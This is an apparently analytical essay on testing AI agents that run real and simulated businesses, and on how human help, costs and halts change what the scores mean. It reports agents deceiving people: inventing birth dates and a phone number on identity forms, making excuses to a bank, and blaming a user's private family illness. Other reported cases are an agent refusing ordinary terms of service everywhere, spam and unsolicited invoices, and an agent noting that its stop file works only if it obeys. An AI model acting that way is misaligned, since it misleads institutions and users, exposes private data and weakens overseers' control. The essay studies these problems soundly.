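Tally decided to sell a $39 playbook about running a business the way Tally does. It needed to sell 257 copies to reach its target. By the evening of the second day, in late September 2026, it had sold none and spent nothing. It had also found another AI agent that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and still showed no revenue.

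The site's rules forbid spam, fake reviews, fake personas and "pretending a human is behind this". The last rule keeps customers from thinking that a person is answering them, although a human is legally behind the business. Tally acknowledges that when it runs in the cloud, the STOP file meant to halt it works only if it chooses to obey. Its actual restraints are the card's $100 limit and the narrow access keys, both of which the human chose before stepping back. All of this comes from Tally itself, so it needs checking.

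Skyfall AI, the startup that wants to buy a business for up to $1 million, plans a similar division of work between people and AI. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) relays a Forbes report that people will keep only the legal and regulatory duties: signing the acquisition documents, setting up banking and filing taxes. The AI's goal is to double revenue within six months, and Skyfall plans to document the experiment publicly, including any failures.

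These duties require more judgement than one would guess from the list. Somebody at Skyfall has to choose which company to buy, which determines what the AI will sell, to whom, and from what starting point. An established firm also comes with customers and suppliers, which Quinn and Tally had to find for themselves. Whoever signs a US tax return declares under penalty of perjury that it is true, so that person has to check the books and form some opinion of them. The target is also a little weak, because a company can double its revenue by spending more to win customers than they bring in. Claude's funeral business shows how that might happen.

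### Stopping, asking and lying at an identity check

An organiser cannot fill in every form in advance because she does not know which websites the agent will want to use. In MMM-Bench, the agents encountered such forms during the run, and Faisal reports that the three models handled them differently.

Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. The law did not require this, since Astra's click would normally have bound the company. Refusing was more justified where the terms ask users to confirm that they are adults, since software cannot truthfully do so. But because Astra refused everywhere, it could not use ordinary services unless a person accepted the terms, which may explain some of the 21 requests.

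A date of birth is harder for an agent to supply, because it must be the account holder's or that of the human who represents the company. An honest agent would have to get it from that person. Neon twice made one up. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

Faisal does not name the websites, so it is unclear how serious Neon's inventions were. A made-up birth date does little harm on a site that asks only to keep out children. On a payment company's form, it would misdescribe the person the company has to identify, and the business would be responsible. Invented dates are most likely to be accepted where nobody checks them, so the organiser may not learn of them unless she reads the agent's logs. If the website later asks for a passport, hers will not match, and she may lose the account. Nobody can rank the models' honesty from two false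 dates and one refusal without knowing how many of these forms each model met.

The evaluation company Vals AI ran a simulated test of personal assistants in which the agents had no person to ask. *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes how six AI agents tried to recover £350 for a cancelled train journey. The user had missed the claims deadline by a week. She told her agent to try everything, warned that she would do nothing herself, and could not be reached afterwards. The agents could read the real web, but a language model answered all their messages as the train company, the bank and everybody else.

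All six requested a chargeback, which reverses a card payment, from the user's bank. The bank wanted to confirm her identity first. The user had said only that she would be unavailable, but each time the bank offered another way to confirm her identity, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a new excuse: she was abroad, she was in a remote area with no phone signal, or she could not reasonably send documents by post.

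Unlike Neon's lies, which got it through a form, these only explained why nobody had completed a check, and they didn't help the agent. The bank received 152 messages from the six agents, opened no disputes and approved no chargebacks. A human bank clerk might have replied differently from a language model, but would probably not have been allowed to skip the check.

The user's instructions ruled out asking her and discouraged stopping, which pushed the agents towards some kind of evasion. The agents did this to different degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages in twelve simulated weeks, while Grok 4.7 sent 187 in 15 days. The lack of anyone to ask cannot fully explain the evasion, because Neon invented its birth dates in a test where other agents were filing requests for help.

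An agent that is honest on one form may not be honest elsewhere. Fable 5.1, an earlier version of the model that refused to enter a false birth date, also took part in the refund test. It read in the user's private email that her mother was ill, told five organisations, and falsely blamed the illness for the late claim.

A score based on profit alone does not reflect any of this. Suppose three agents run identical umbrella shops, and each wants to join an online marketplace that asks for the seller's date of birth. The first agent gives up, the second asks the organiser, who enters her own, and the third invents one. If selling there adds $300 in profit, the second and third agents get the same score, and the first scores $300 lower although it did nothing wrong.

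MMM-Bench happened to rank the cautious Astra first and Neon last. Astra won because it bought fewer ads. The scoring didn't penalize Neon's false birth dates, so Neon would have come first with enough extra sales. A website that discovers a false birth date may close the account and delay access to the money in it, but it could take weeks to notice, and a 77-hour test would be over by then.

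## When does human help change what a result means?

Human help changes what a result means when it gives the business something that the test was meant to measure and that the AI agent could not have provided. Signing a bank form seldom does this, but suggesting what to sell can, even if it takes ten seconds. The number of times people stepped in and the hours they worked are therefore not reliable guides to whether their help changed what the result means.

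In most cases, the test is whether the business would have done just as well with a clerk in the person's place. This imagined clerk has the same legal standing and can do the same physical work, but carries out the AI agent's written instructions exactly and never comments. If so, the person supplied only legal standing or labour. If the business would have done worse, the person supplied judgement, and the result is partly due to them.

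The instructions have to come from the AI agent. If an organiser wrote "refuse any order above $50" on a card and a clerk applied the rule without thinking, the judgement would still be the organiser's.

### The four roles and the silent clerk

A clerk can usually fill the legal role. In *I Let an AI Agent Set Up My Payout Account*, the developer sai-builder had an agent complete a sales platform's payout form. The agent looked up the bank and branch codes, wrote the account holder's name three ways, split the address into the right fields and corrected the entries that the form rejected. The developer supplied an account number, a date of birth and a home address, and concluded that a person would still have to prove their identity. This is a single anecdote from someone who sells prompts for AI agents, but it shows how little commercial skill the legal role can involve.

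The clerk is a worse substitute when the signer is supposed to read the document before signing, as with a tax return. This matters to the test only if the signer's corrections reach the agent while it is still making decisions.

A clerk in the physical role can stock shelves and carry boxes, but shop work rarely stays that simple. At the Stockholm café, a clerk who said nothing would have put Mona's eggs in the high-speed oven.

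The decision role fails the test by definition, though to varying degrees. Advice the agent ignores adds nothing, and neither does an approver who would have approved everything.

Rescue is harder to classify because it often consists of money. A clerk could pay the shop's overdue bill from the organiser's account without using any judgement, but the business would then have spent money that its own accounts don't show. The clerk test therefore needs a second question about whether the business paid the market price for the help. If it didn't, the organiser has subsidised the business.

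Stopping a run does take judgement. A clerk would have let Quinn go on invoicing strangers until the three days were up.

### Six hard cases

*Approving a purchase.* The clerk approves everything, so an approver contributes only by refusing orders. Suppose the umbrella shop's agent proposes 200 orders. The organiser approves 199 and refuses one, for $8,000 of beach parasols in November, and the shop ends the season with a profit of $1,500. If the clerk had approved that order too and the parasols hadn't sold, the shop would have lost $6,500. The organiser can truthfully report that she approved 99.5% of the agent's orders, but that figure is useless unless she also reports the size of the order she refused.

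*Choosing which company to register.* Filing the papers is clerical if the agent has picked the name, the state and the line of business, but if the organiser picks them before the start, the agent inherits her decisions. The name hardly matters, but the choice of an existing business with products and customers matters a great deal, as it will for Skyfall. Such set-up distorts comparisons between agents less. Every business in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench began with the same tools and $1,000, so the set-up cannot easily explain why one model beat another, although it may have helped or hindered all three models.

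In Anthropic's first office shop, Claudius paid for physical labour but could ask people questions for free. For a test of autonomy, this is close to backwards, since a clerk could have done the labour.

Some answers require no judgement. A clerk can count the cans in the fridge and report the number, but deciding whether to cut the price is beyond a clerk's role. The onion contract in the second phase of Project Vend falls between these cases. Anyone told to look up the law on onion futures could have reported it, but neither agent had asked. An employee volunteered the warning, and the valuable part was knowing that there was something to look up. Questions that people put to the agent can give the same kind of help. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its attendance rules, which a clerk who spoke only when asked would not have done.

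*Lending a good credit record.* Suppose the shop needs to borrow $10,000 for six months. A lender charges 8% a year if the organiser guarantees the loan and 20% if she doesn't. Her guarantee cuts the interest from $1,000 to $400, so a reported profit of $500 would have been a loss of $100 without it. She has made no decisions about the umbrella business, but a clerk could replace her only if his credit were as good as hers. Her credit record is an asset, like a van, and the shop should pay her what a commercial guarantor would charge for the risk.

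*Restarting a stuck agent.* In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with five human interventions. They attribute four to Apple's policies or to infrastructure, including a crash in the software that kept the agent running, though they call their classification of the crash a "judgment call". The classification seems sound, because a clerk told to "restart the program if it stops" could have dealt with the crash. Restarting an agent that is still running but has spent six hours refining its logo would be more substantial help, because somebody must decide that it is stuck, and the restart may clear a bad plan out of its working memory.

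The fifth intervention shows a limit of the clerk test. The agent lost track of login details it already had, asked for help, and then found an access key by itself. A clerk could have given the reminder by reading from the set-up notes, so the help need not have involved any judgement. Kapoor and colleagues still count the episode as the agent's own failing, and rightly, because it failed to remember something over a long task. They were looking at why the agent needed help, while the clerk test covers only what the help contributed, and an outsider would want to know both.

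When an agent hires a worker and pays her from its own budget, what she adds counts towards the agent's result. Suppose the umbrella shop's agent advertises for a designer and chooses one. Her work takes plenty of judgement, and no clerk could replace her, but the agent found her, judged her work and paid her, as a human shopkeeper would have done. Her contribution no longer counts in this way if the organiser guarantees her wages or pays part of them, as Andon Labs apparently does at its shop and café. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's September announcement, reports that both businesses were losing money and that high rents and wages made their task harder.

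In an extreme case, the agent could pay a manager $5,000 to run everything and keep the remaining profit. It would still have made money, and it might pass under Suleyman's wording. The result would be very weak evidence that the agent can do a manager's work, although it would provide evidence that the agent can choose one.

### Errors in both directions

Unrecorded human judgement and subsidies make an agent look more capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this risk in tests that let people step in. They report that people spent about eight hours setting up the computer, logging and accounts before the agent built and submitted its app in about 45 minutes. Reporting only the 45 minutes would give too favourable a picture, though the same set-up could serve for many later apps.

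Legal and technical barriers have the opposite effect. Apple prevents software from operating the dialogs in which a user confirms a login with a second device, so even a far better agent would stop there. Similarly, an agent that fails an identity check because it has no passport may still be able to price products.

Simulated tests avoid the problem because they don't require identity documents. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, compared with $11,181.87 for Claude Opus 5. A slightly newer version of Astra then sold nothing to real customers in MMM-Bench. This difference can't be attributed to legal barriers, because MMM-Bench also involved real customers, real advertising and a 77-hour deadline.

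The same run can both overstate and understate an agent's ability, and the result is still misleading if the two errors cancel out. Suppose a marketplace rejects the umbrella shop's agent because it has no birth date, which costs it $300 in profit, and the organiser's tip about golf umbrellas earns it $300. The final balance is what it would have been without either event, but it is a bad measure of the agent, which lost sales for a reason unrelated to its ability and gained others through somebody else's idea.

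### Is dealing with institutions part of the job?

One could object that this excuses the agent too easily, because much of running a business consists of dealing with banks, landlords, tax offices and platforms, and a founder who cannot open an account has failed at an important part of the job. Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple app because they wanted to see whether an agent could manage certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. Suleyman also counted negotiating contracts and dealing with manufacturers among the AI's tasks.

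The objection is right about paperwork. An agent that misreads a form, misses a landlord's deadline or cannot explain its business to a bank has shown a weakness that would also hurt a human founder. But the objection does not separate skill at dealing with an institution from eligibility to deal with it. A bank will usually require an adult to take responsibility for a sixteen-year-old's business account. If she runs a profitable umbrella stall through her mother's account, the bank's requirement does not show that she is bad at business.

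Human founders also get a lot of help. They pay lawyers to draft contracts, accountants to do the books and staff to serve customers, and they borrow from banks. We still say the founder built the company, even if a lawyer signed documents for it. It is hard to see why a human proxy's signature should make an AI agent's achievement count for less.

I think this reply succeeds for help that the agent chooses and pays for. The comparison fails when the organiser provides the help. A founder picks her own lawyer, pays the bill and can ignore the advice, whereas Claudius paid nothing for its questions and had no say in who answered them. A founder's lawyer also doesn't normally have the power to halt the business, replace its manager and publish an account of how it went.

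The fairest comparison would give a human founder the same budget, deadline and help as the agent. This is easy in a simulation. According to technews, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline in the original Vending-Bench in May 2025. In a real-money test, the human would have to accept odd restrictions, such as sending every physical task to a clerk and never appearing in person. Without such a comparison, an average loss of $89 or $203 per business is hard to interpret, because a person with $1,000 and 77 hours to start a business might easily lose as much.

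### What 21 requests for help might have cost

MMM-Bench can show how much the treatment of human help matters. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6.2 Astra's five businesses lost $18, $30, $64, $81 and $254, or $447 in all. Claude Fable 5.2's lost $95, $104, $134, $177 and $503, or $1,013. Astra lost $566 less, but it also filed 21 requests for human help, according to Faisal.

If somebody had granted all 21 requests and Andon Labs had charged Astra the same price for each, Fable would have won at any price above $26.95, which is Astra's $566 lead divided by 21. This assumes that Fable's help cost nothing and that everything else stayed the same.

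| Price per request | Astra's loss | Fable's loss, no requests | Fable's loss, 10 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $447 | $1,013 | $1,013 |
| $3 | $510 | $1,013 | $1,043 |
| $27 | $1,014 | $1,013 | $1,283 |
| $40 | $1,287 | $1,013 | $1,413 |

At $40, Astra would even have fallen behind Gemini 4 Neon, which lost $1,282, if Neon's help was also free. That is plausible, since Neon completed tasks that the other models sent to a human.

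This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The rules allowed no human help, so perhaps nobody granted any request, in which case there is nothing to charge for and the official ranking stands. Fable also seems to have asked for help. If it made 10 requests (an illustrative number), the price at which the ranking reverses would rise to about $51. If it made 21 or more, no price would reverse the ranking. Astra might also have sold something if 21 obstacles had been removed.

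The ranking depends on what the 21 requests were for, because that determines whether $27 per request is a reasonable price. A clerk on $36 an hour would have to spend 45 minutes on each request to cost that much. Accepting a website's terms takes a minute or two. If each request took five minutes, it would cost $3, and Astra would keep most of its lead. If the requests were for something like a phone call to a supplier or a check on a product, $27 would be cheap.

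Chance matters at least as much as the price. Fable's funeral-programme business lost $503, about half of the model's total. If that business had broken even, the gap would have been $63, and a charge of just over $3 would have reversed the order. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when such a test is run only a few times, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. Five businesses per model are too few to rule that out.

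The second missing cost is computing, which Andon Labs did not publish for MMM-Bench. In the three-day test that Bottleneck Labs published in September, computing cost about $400 per agent. If it cost the same for each MMM-Bench business, the total for each model's five businesses would be about $2,000, more than any model's reported loss.

An equal charge would leave the ranking alone. But if Astra's computing had cost over $113 more per business than Fable's, that difference would have erased Astra's lead without any charge for help. Both omitted costs fit into one condition, where *p* is the price of a request and *n* is the number that Fable made. Fable wins if

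(21 − *n*) × *p* + (Astra's computing cost − Fable's computing cost) > $566.

The computing term could just as well be negative. Fable ran busier businesses and may have used more computing, which would widen Astra's lead.

Computing costs also depend partly on how slowly institutions work. The App Store agent spent about $1,000, but only $25 of it on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review, which took ten days. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to subagents and kept shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Accounts that left out computing would hide both the waste and how the agent reduced it.

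Penalizing requests for help has its own drawback, because an agent that knows about the penalty may invent an answer instead of asking. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that avoidable human inputs would count against it, but that it could hand over obstacles such as captchas without penalty. The agent made up a phone number when filling in Apple's form, and the researchers suspect their instructions may have encouraged this.

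### What a sceptic and an optimist can infer

Sceptics who doubt that today's models have the general ability to run a business can fairly point out that all fifteen MMM-Bench businesses lost money even before computing costs. Some of the failures had nothing to do with legal or banking rules. Astra turned away customers it could have served, and Fable spent too much on advertising funeral programmes. Both were poor commercial judgements, which a human proxy would not have prevented unless he had also offered advice.

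Separate evidence of weak judgement comes from office work, where identity checks hardly arise. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, so the sceptic need not rely on a 77-hour test alone.

The sceptic cannot fairly count the refused terms of service and the missing birth dates as failures of business skill. Fable may have lost some sales by refusing to enter a false date, but that isn't evidence that it lacked the skill to make them.

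An optimist can fairly say that Fable thought up businesses, built their websites, bought advertisements and sold things to strangers in four cases out of five, within 77 hours. Its human proxies do not seem to have supplied the ideas. If that is right, the sales would still be Fable's even if a clerk had held the accounts. The optimist may also expect better paperwork to remove some of the remaining obstacles, even if the models don't improve.

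The run doesn't provide enough evidence for stronger claims. Speaking about the office vending machine, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He may be right about choosing and pricing snacks, but people stocked the machine.

Anthropic made more modest claims about what an AI-run shop could show. Failure would suggest that "vibe management", or leaving a business to an AI on loose instructions, was not yet going to follow "vibe coding", the same approach to writing software. Success would suggest ways for existing businesses to grow faster. That second conclusion can hold even if people helped a good deal, because an existing business already has a legal owner, a bank account and staff who speak up when an order looks wrong. Showing that an AI can manage without such colleagues would require a run in which the people, like the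 clerk, did not speak up.

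## How have test designers limited and recorded human help?

Test designers have used seven main methods. They supply the accounts before the test starts and then step back, charge the AI agent for human labour, log its requests for help, ban help, publish the full record of the run, require a person's approval for large payments, or simulate the business so that the agent needs no human proxy. Most tests combine several. Every method except simulation leaves people some way to affect the result unnoticed.

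### Supplying the accounts, then withdrawing

The most common approach is to finish the legal work before the test starts. A person opens the bank account, loads a card, hands over the passwords and steps back, as Tally's owner did. This suits short tests best. Wren Collective's *Field notes from an AI agent given £20 and 12 months* describes a longer test in which a human operator handles banking and legal compliance while the agent tries to build a business. The agent wrote the account itself, under a pseudonym, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates why long tests are harder to set up in advance. Over a year, tax returns fall due, cards expire and the bank may ask new questions, so the operator has to stay involved.

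Summaries of a test can also omit decisions made during set-up. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) gives more detail on Bottleneck Labs' July test, in which Saul ran the GutCheck app. Staff arranged App Store permissions in advance so that Apple's human compliance checks would not delay Saul, and a program regularly sent Saul the message "continue". Both tasks were routine, and the full prompt had more influence. According to the prompt, the company would close for good unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly, and unspent money would count for nothing. Saul therefore had no reason to save, whereas in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench every unspent dollar counted towards the score.

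### Charging for labour

When a business pays a fee for human help, as Anthropic's first office shop did for physical labour, its profit figure reflects that cost.

Advice, which Claudius got for free, is harder to price. An employee's later warning about onion futures took perhaps a minute, which would be worth 50 cents at $30 an hour. Charging for the trouble the warning prevented would be unfair, since a human shopkeeper pays a lawyer for the lawyer's time. A reasonable charge would be the market rate for someone qualified to give the advice, including any minimum fee such people normally charge.

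*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) contains a formula that could include this charge. An AI agent funds itself when

expected revenue ≥ model costs + tool costs + cloud costs + transaction fees + cost of retries.

Cloud costs are the costs of rented computers and storage, and retries are failed attempts that the agent has to repeat. The formula has no term for human work, but a real-money test needs one, because a shop that covers its computing bill while someone stocks its shelves for free is not covering all its costs.

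### Logging requests for help

GPT-6.2 Astra asked for help 21 times in MMM-Bench, but only that total is known. A total gives a correction to a file name the same weight as an instruction that changes how an agent works. A more useful log would give the time and wording of each request, the person's response and what changed as a result. cybertronai's *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape* keeps a similar record for a software project, listing the time, exact words and effect of each message from the user. In one message, the user told the agents to stop relying on him until they had finished, and they completed eight more rounds of work without him.

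A log of requests also misses help that nobody asked for. *ProSoftArena* (2026) compared two ways of helping agents that use professional software. When people could take over whenever they saw fit, the model Qwen2.5-VL's success rate on one group of tasks rose from 6.7% to 66.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 44.6 to 12.5. When people helped only on request, the gains were small because the models seldom asked. So a request log would have been empty in the arrangement where people helped more. The models tested were older, and Astra evidently asks for help more readily.

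Most human help is information. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people who had worked with AI agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Human help got 76% of the tasks moving again, and the agents recovered on their own in 23%. People mostly added context or clarified what they wanted (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work in 3.2% of cases and took it over in 0.7%. Memories are imperfect, and the survey leaves out minor difficulties, but an organiser who logs only takeovers would probably miss nearly all the help.

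### Banning help

A ban on human help makes agents easier to compare because all of them must work alone. But it would rule out most physical shops, and in MMM-Bench it may have put the more scrupulous models at a disadvantage.

In fastcraft-ai's comparison of AI coding tools, participants may intervene, but they must track every intervention, submit unsuccessful runs as well as successful ones, and not repeat a run to get a better time. These rules avoid a problem with enforcing a ban on help by discarding every run in which somebody helped, which would leave only the runs that happened to go smoothly.

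### Publishing the full record

For its September test of seven agents, Bottleneck Labs saved screenshots and every message, tool call and piece of reasoning, and put each agent's record online. Outsiders can check the company's account against these records, which most tests don't allow. But the agents made 27,053 tool calls, and reading them at ten seconds each would take about 75 hours, slightly longer than the test itself. The records also don't show what staff said to one another or did on their own computers.

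Tally's public log is weaker evidence because Tally writes it, as Running Unattended openly states. Tally found two errors in the notes it uses as memory, and it acknowledges that a session that has stopped running cannot report that it stopped.

A short list of interventions can be more useful than a complete record because readers can quickly see which results to set aside. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) provides such a list for a group of AI trading agents. From 13 to 25 August, the software that automatically closes losing or profitable positions was off because a setting had been changed during a technical migration. Of 2,627 exits from trades, 323 (12.3%) came from reconciliation jobs, events at the trading venue or the end of a run, rather than from the agent's own exit rules. The paper also states that it does not claim the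 agents operated without supervision.

### Requiring approval above a limit

An organiser can let the agent make small payments freely and review the large ones. None of the main tests seems to have had a published dollar threshold. In the office vending businesses, a person completed every purchase. Meow's settings would let an organiser require approval only for payments over a set amount, such as $100.

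The agent could get around that limit by splitting a $900 umbrella order into ten orders of $90, so the organiser also needs a daily cap. She should record the size of every order she refuses. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) warn in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that approvers can lose interest and start approving everything. They add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none. Requiring approval may therefore make a test little safer, while making it harder to tell who earned the profit.

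The table shows how each method deals with the four human roles.

| Method | Legal role | Physical role | Decision role | Rescue role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply accounts, then withdraw | Mostly over before the start | No limit | Set-up choices easily overlooked | Limited only if nobody adds money |
| Charge for labour | Usually free | Priced | Free in Project Vend | Usually free |
| Log requests | Recorded if the agent asks | Recorded if the agent asks | Misses unrequested advice | Misses halts and top-ups |
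| Ban help | Banned only after the start | Rules out most shops | Banned | Banned, except for halting |
| Publish the record | Mostly outside the record | Mostly outside the record | Shows messages to the agent | Shows some repairs |
| Approve large payments | Approver often holds the account | No limit | Adds a veto | Prevents some losses |
| Simulate the business | Nobody needed | Software does the work | Nobody available | Nobody available |

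### Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year in business

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives each model $500 and a simulated year to make money from one vending machine in San Francisco. The site costs $2 a day. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, and uses software tools to move deliveries from storage to the machine. Sales depend on factors including price, day of the week, season and weather.

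Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries run late, reliable firms go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent learns from its prompt that the company it works for will provide no further help. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

These were the five highest scores in September 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which later competed in MMM-Bench. Each score is an average of five runs.

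| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,936.76 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619.37 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047.03 ± $1,604 |

Claude Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.7 is only $245, far smaller than the margins on either score, so their order means little.

Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure without having a human play for a year. It started with the most profitable product that models had found in early runs, family-size bags of Doritos. It then assumed that a good negotiator could halve the supplier's price and that a good analyst could use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine. That gives $206 a day for 302 days, or a little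 over $62,000. Andon Labs considers these assumptions conservative, and they may be, but a real person would have to keep up the strategy for ten months without a serious mistake. The figure indicates how much higher scores in the simulation could go, but it is poor evidence of what people would earn.

### Why a simulated profit and a real loss don't compare

GPT-5.6 Sol made a profit of about $9,119 in its simulated year. The same model, as Saul, lost $99.50 from its accounts in 24 hours with a real business. Most of the gap of over $9,000 comes from the difference in length, rather than from the bot checks and broken payment tools that Saul ran into. The simulated profit averages $25 a day, so the gap for a single day is about $125. Even $25 is too much to expect from a one-day test, since a vending agent must buy stock before it can sell any.

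By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra made a simulated profit of about $132 in 77 hours, while the newer Astra lost an average of $89 in MMM-Bench.

The businesses differed too. A vending machine has a location, a kind of product people already buy, and a formula that generates a steady flow of customers. The MMM-Bench agents had to find both a product and buyers. Saul already had a product, but 褚 reports that the model ran at medium reasoning effort. Any of these differences could matter more than the lack of human help.

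Chance also affects the comparison. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated year of business, ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.5 sold nothing in two of its five runs. Someone who had run it only once, with real money, could have concluded that it was unable to sell.

*Business Arena* (2026) defends simulation on the grounds that nobody can undo a real loss or keep market conditions the same between runs. Its agent runs an international wholesale shop, using products and prices from real Alibaba.com listings, and must get approvals before entering a market. An organiser could isolate the effect of human help in such a simulation by running the same shop with and without a person who supplies the approvals.

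Other tests combine real and simulated parts. Vals AI's refund test used the live web but simulated the replies. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. The agents paid in a stablecoin through x402, so they could buy without a bank account. Three models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without payment or budget errors, but nine fell for a seller's trick at least once. Most of the successful tricks were repeat charges and quotes above the list price. Counting both data and computing costs, the researchers estimated that Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21 of every $100 and GPT-6 Luna almost $71. This is fairly direct evidence that agents can waste money even when no identity check blocks their purchases.

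### Measuring autonomy separately from profit

Several researchers have proposed ways to measure how much help an agent needs. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot give it instructions.

A proposed method called "assisted evaluation" finds an agent's level of autonomy by measuring how much human help it needs to meet a set target. The agent first works alone. If it fails, it tries again with a person who only approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, with help increasing until it succeeds. The person logs every contribution. Suppose the target for an agent running the umbrella shop is a profit of $500 a month. The agent loses $200 alone, makes $100 with approvals and makes $600 with advice, so it belongs at the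 consultant level.

This would be hard to do with real money, because the weather changes between rounds and some customers will already have bought an umbrella. The organiser would need a simulation or many similar shops running at the same time. The levels also measure only how much the agent depends on people, so Gemini 4 Neon would probably rank above Astra even though it invented birth dates. An autonomy score therefore needs a measure of honesty beside it.

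*HAS-Bench* (2026) defines a human intervention rate, which is the share of all steps that people take. In the September test, this rate is less than 0.01% if each tool call is a step and stopping two agents counts as two more, although those two steps ended two of the seven runs. The rescue rate, the proportion of tasks the agent fails alone but completes once a person takes part, is more informative because it shows what the help achieved. HAS-Bench also scores whether an agent asks for authorisation at sensible moments or bothers people about trivial actions. Such a score would help to interpret Astra's 21 requests.

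*Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) recommends that evaluators consider the amount of human labour as well as the quality of the result. Organisers of a real-money test could do this by publishing the hours people worked next to the profit. Hours are a crude measure of human influence, but any organiser can record them.

### Stopping a run and scoring what is left

The people who run a test are responsible for any harm it causes, so they must be free to halt it whenever they think they should. The AI can still have a high degree of autonomy, since Feng and colleagues keep an emergency off-switch even at the observer level. But a halted run has no final score, so the organiser must decide what to report.

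Under Vending-Bench 2's bankruptcy rule, a run ends if the agent fails to pay the $2 fee for more than ten days in a row. The rule is the same for every model and does not depend on how long a person is willing to let the run continue.

Harm to outsiders is more difficult to handle. Bottleneck Labs stopped Quinn after people complained about its emails, so the length of the run depended partly on how quickly strangers complained. An organiser could instead list in advance the events that would halt a run, such as billing someone who ordered nothing or giving a false identity on a payment form. A person or a separate program would also have to watch for these events. Bottleneck Labs' software recorded everything Quinn did, but recording alone did not stop the invoices.

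The choice of score can change the result considerably. Suppose an organiser runs five umbrella shops with $1,000 each. Four finish and lose $100 each. The fifth sends invoices to strangers, some of whom pay, and has $1,200 when she stops it. She then refunds $400.

| Treatment of the halted shop | Its result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, with the whole $1,000 lost | −$1,000 | −$280 |
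| Incomplete, left out of the average | None | −$100 |
| Money at the moment of halting | +$200 | −$40 |
| Money after refunds | −$200 | −$120 |

Counting the money at the time of the halt makes the dishonest shop the most successful of the five. Deducting refunds is fairer, though some victims may never ask for their money back. Leaving the shop out is also misleading, because a model that the organiser halted in four runs out of five would be judged only on its one good run. Treating the halt as a failure removes any reward for the invoices, but it would be unfair if she had stopped the shop because of a power cut.

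The cause of the halt should therefore determine the score. If the agent harmed people or broke the rules, the run is a failure. If something outside its control stopped it, the run is incomplete, and the organiser should repeat it if she can. A bankrupt agent can keep its final balance, since running out of money is a business result. Whatever the cause, she should publish the balance after refunds and the number of halted runs. She needs to choose these rules before the test starts, because once she has seen the balances she will know which rules would make the results look best.

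### A one-page reporting form

The form below combines these methods but is not a published standard. The right-hand column shows the entries for Bottleneck Labs' September test, which has one of the fullest public records. The "report card" is the company's summary of the main figures.

| Item | What to report | Bottleneck Labs, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Models, number of runs, length and goal | Seven models, one reported run each, 72 hours, to make as much money as possible |
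| Set-up help | Everything supplied, and hours of work | A computer, $300, email, payment tools and captcha-proof browsing for each agent; no hours in the report card |
| Legal role | Who holds the accounts and signs | Bottleneck Labs supplied the Meow accounts and Stripe units; the holder was presumably the company or one of its staff |
| Physical role | Tasks, hours and price | None apparent |
| Decision role | Advice, approvals and refusals, with amounts | None reported |
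| Help requests | Number made, granted and refused, with minutes spent | No count in the report card; outsiders could look for them in the full records |
| Rescue role | Repairs, added money and halts | Staff halted Quinn and G.R. Hawk, voided all invoices and disabled the email addresses and associated accounts |
| Money | Opening and closing balances, and revenue from strangers | $2,100 at the start, $1,740.20 at the end, no revenue from strangers |
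| Other costs | Computing and human labour | About $2,800 for computing; no figure for labour |
| Stopping | Rules set in advance, actual cause and scoring | Complaints and the discovery of spam led to the halts; no advance rule reported; one combined balance for all seven agents |
| Harm to outsiders | Number of people affected, and remedies | 2,797 emails sent, many of them spam; $12,431 in unsolicited invoices, all voided |
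| Records | What outsiders can inspect | Messages, tool calls, reasoning and screenshots |

The missing labour cost could well exceed what the agents spent. Eight hours of setting up and clearing up at $50 an hour would come to $400, more than the $359.80 that left the seven accounts.

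## Would a legal status for AI agents remove the need for people?

A new legal status could let an AI-run business trade with fewer people lending it their names, but none of the main proposals would remove the need for people. The most detailed proposal comes from Delaware, where officials want to test an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would be the company's legal manager, but a person or an ordinary company would still have to found it, fund it and go to court for it.

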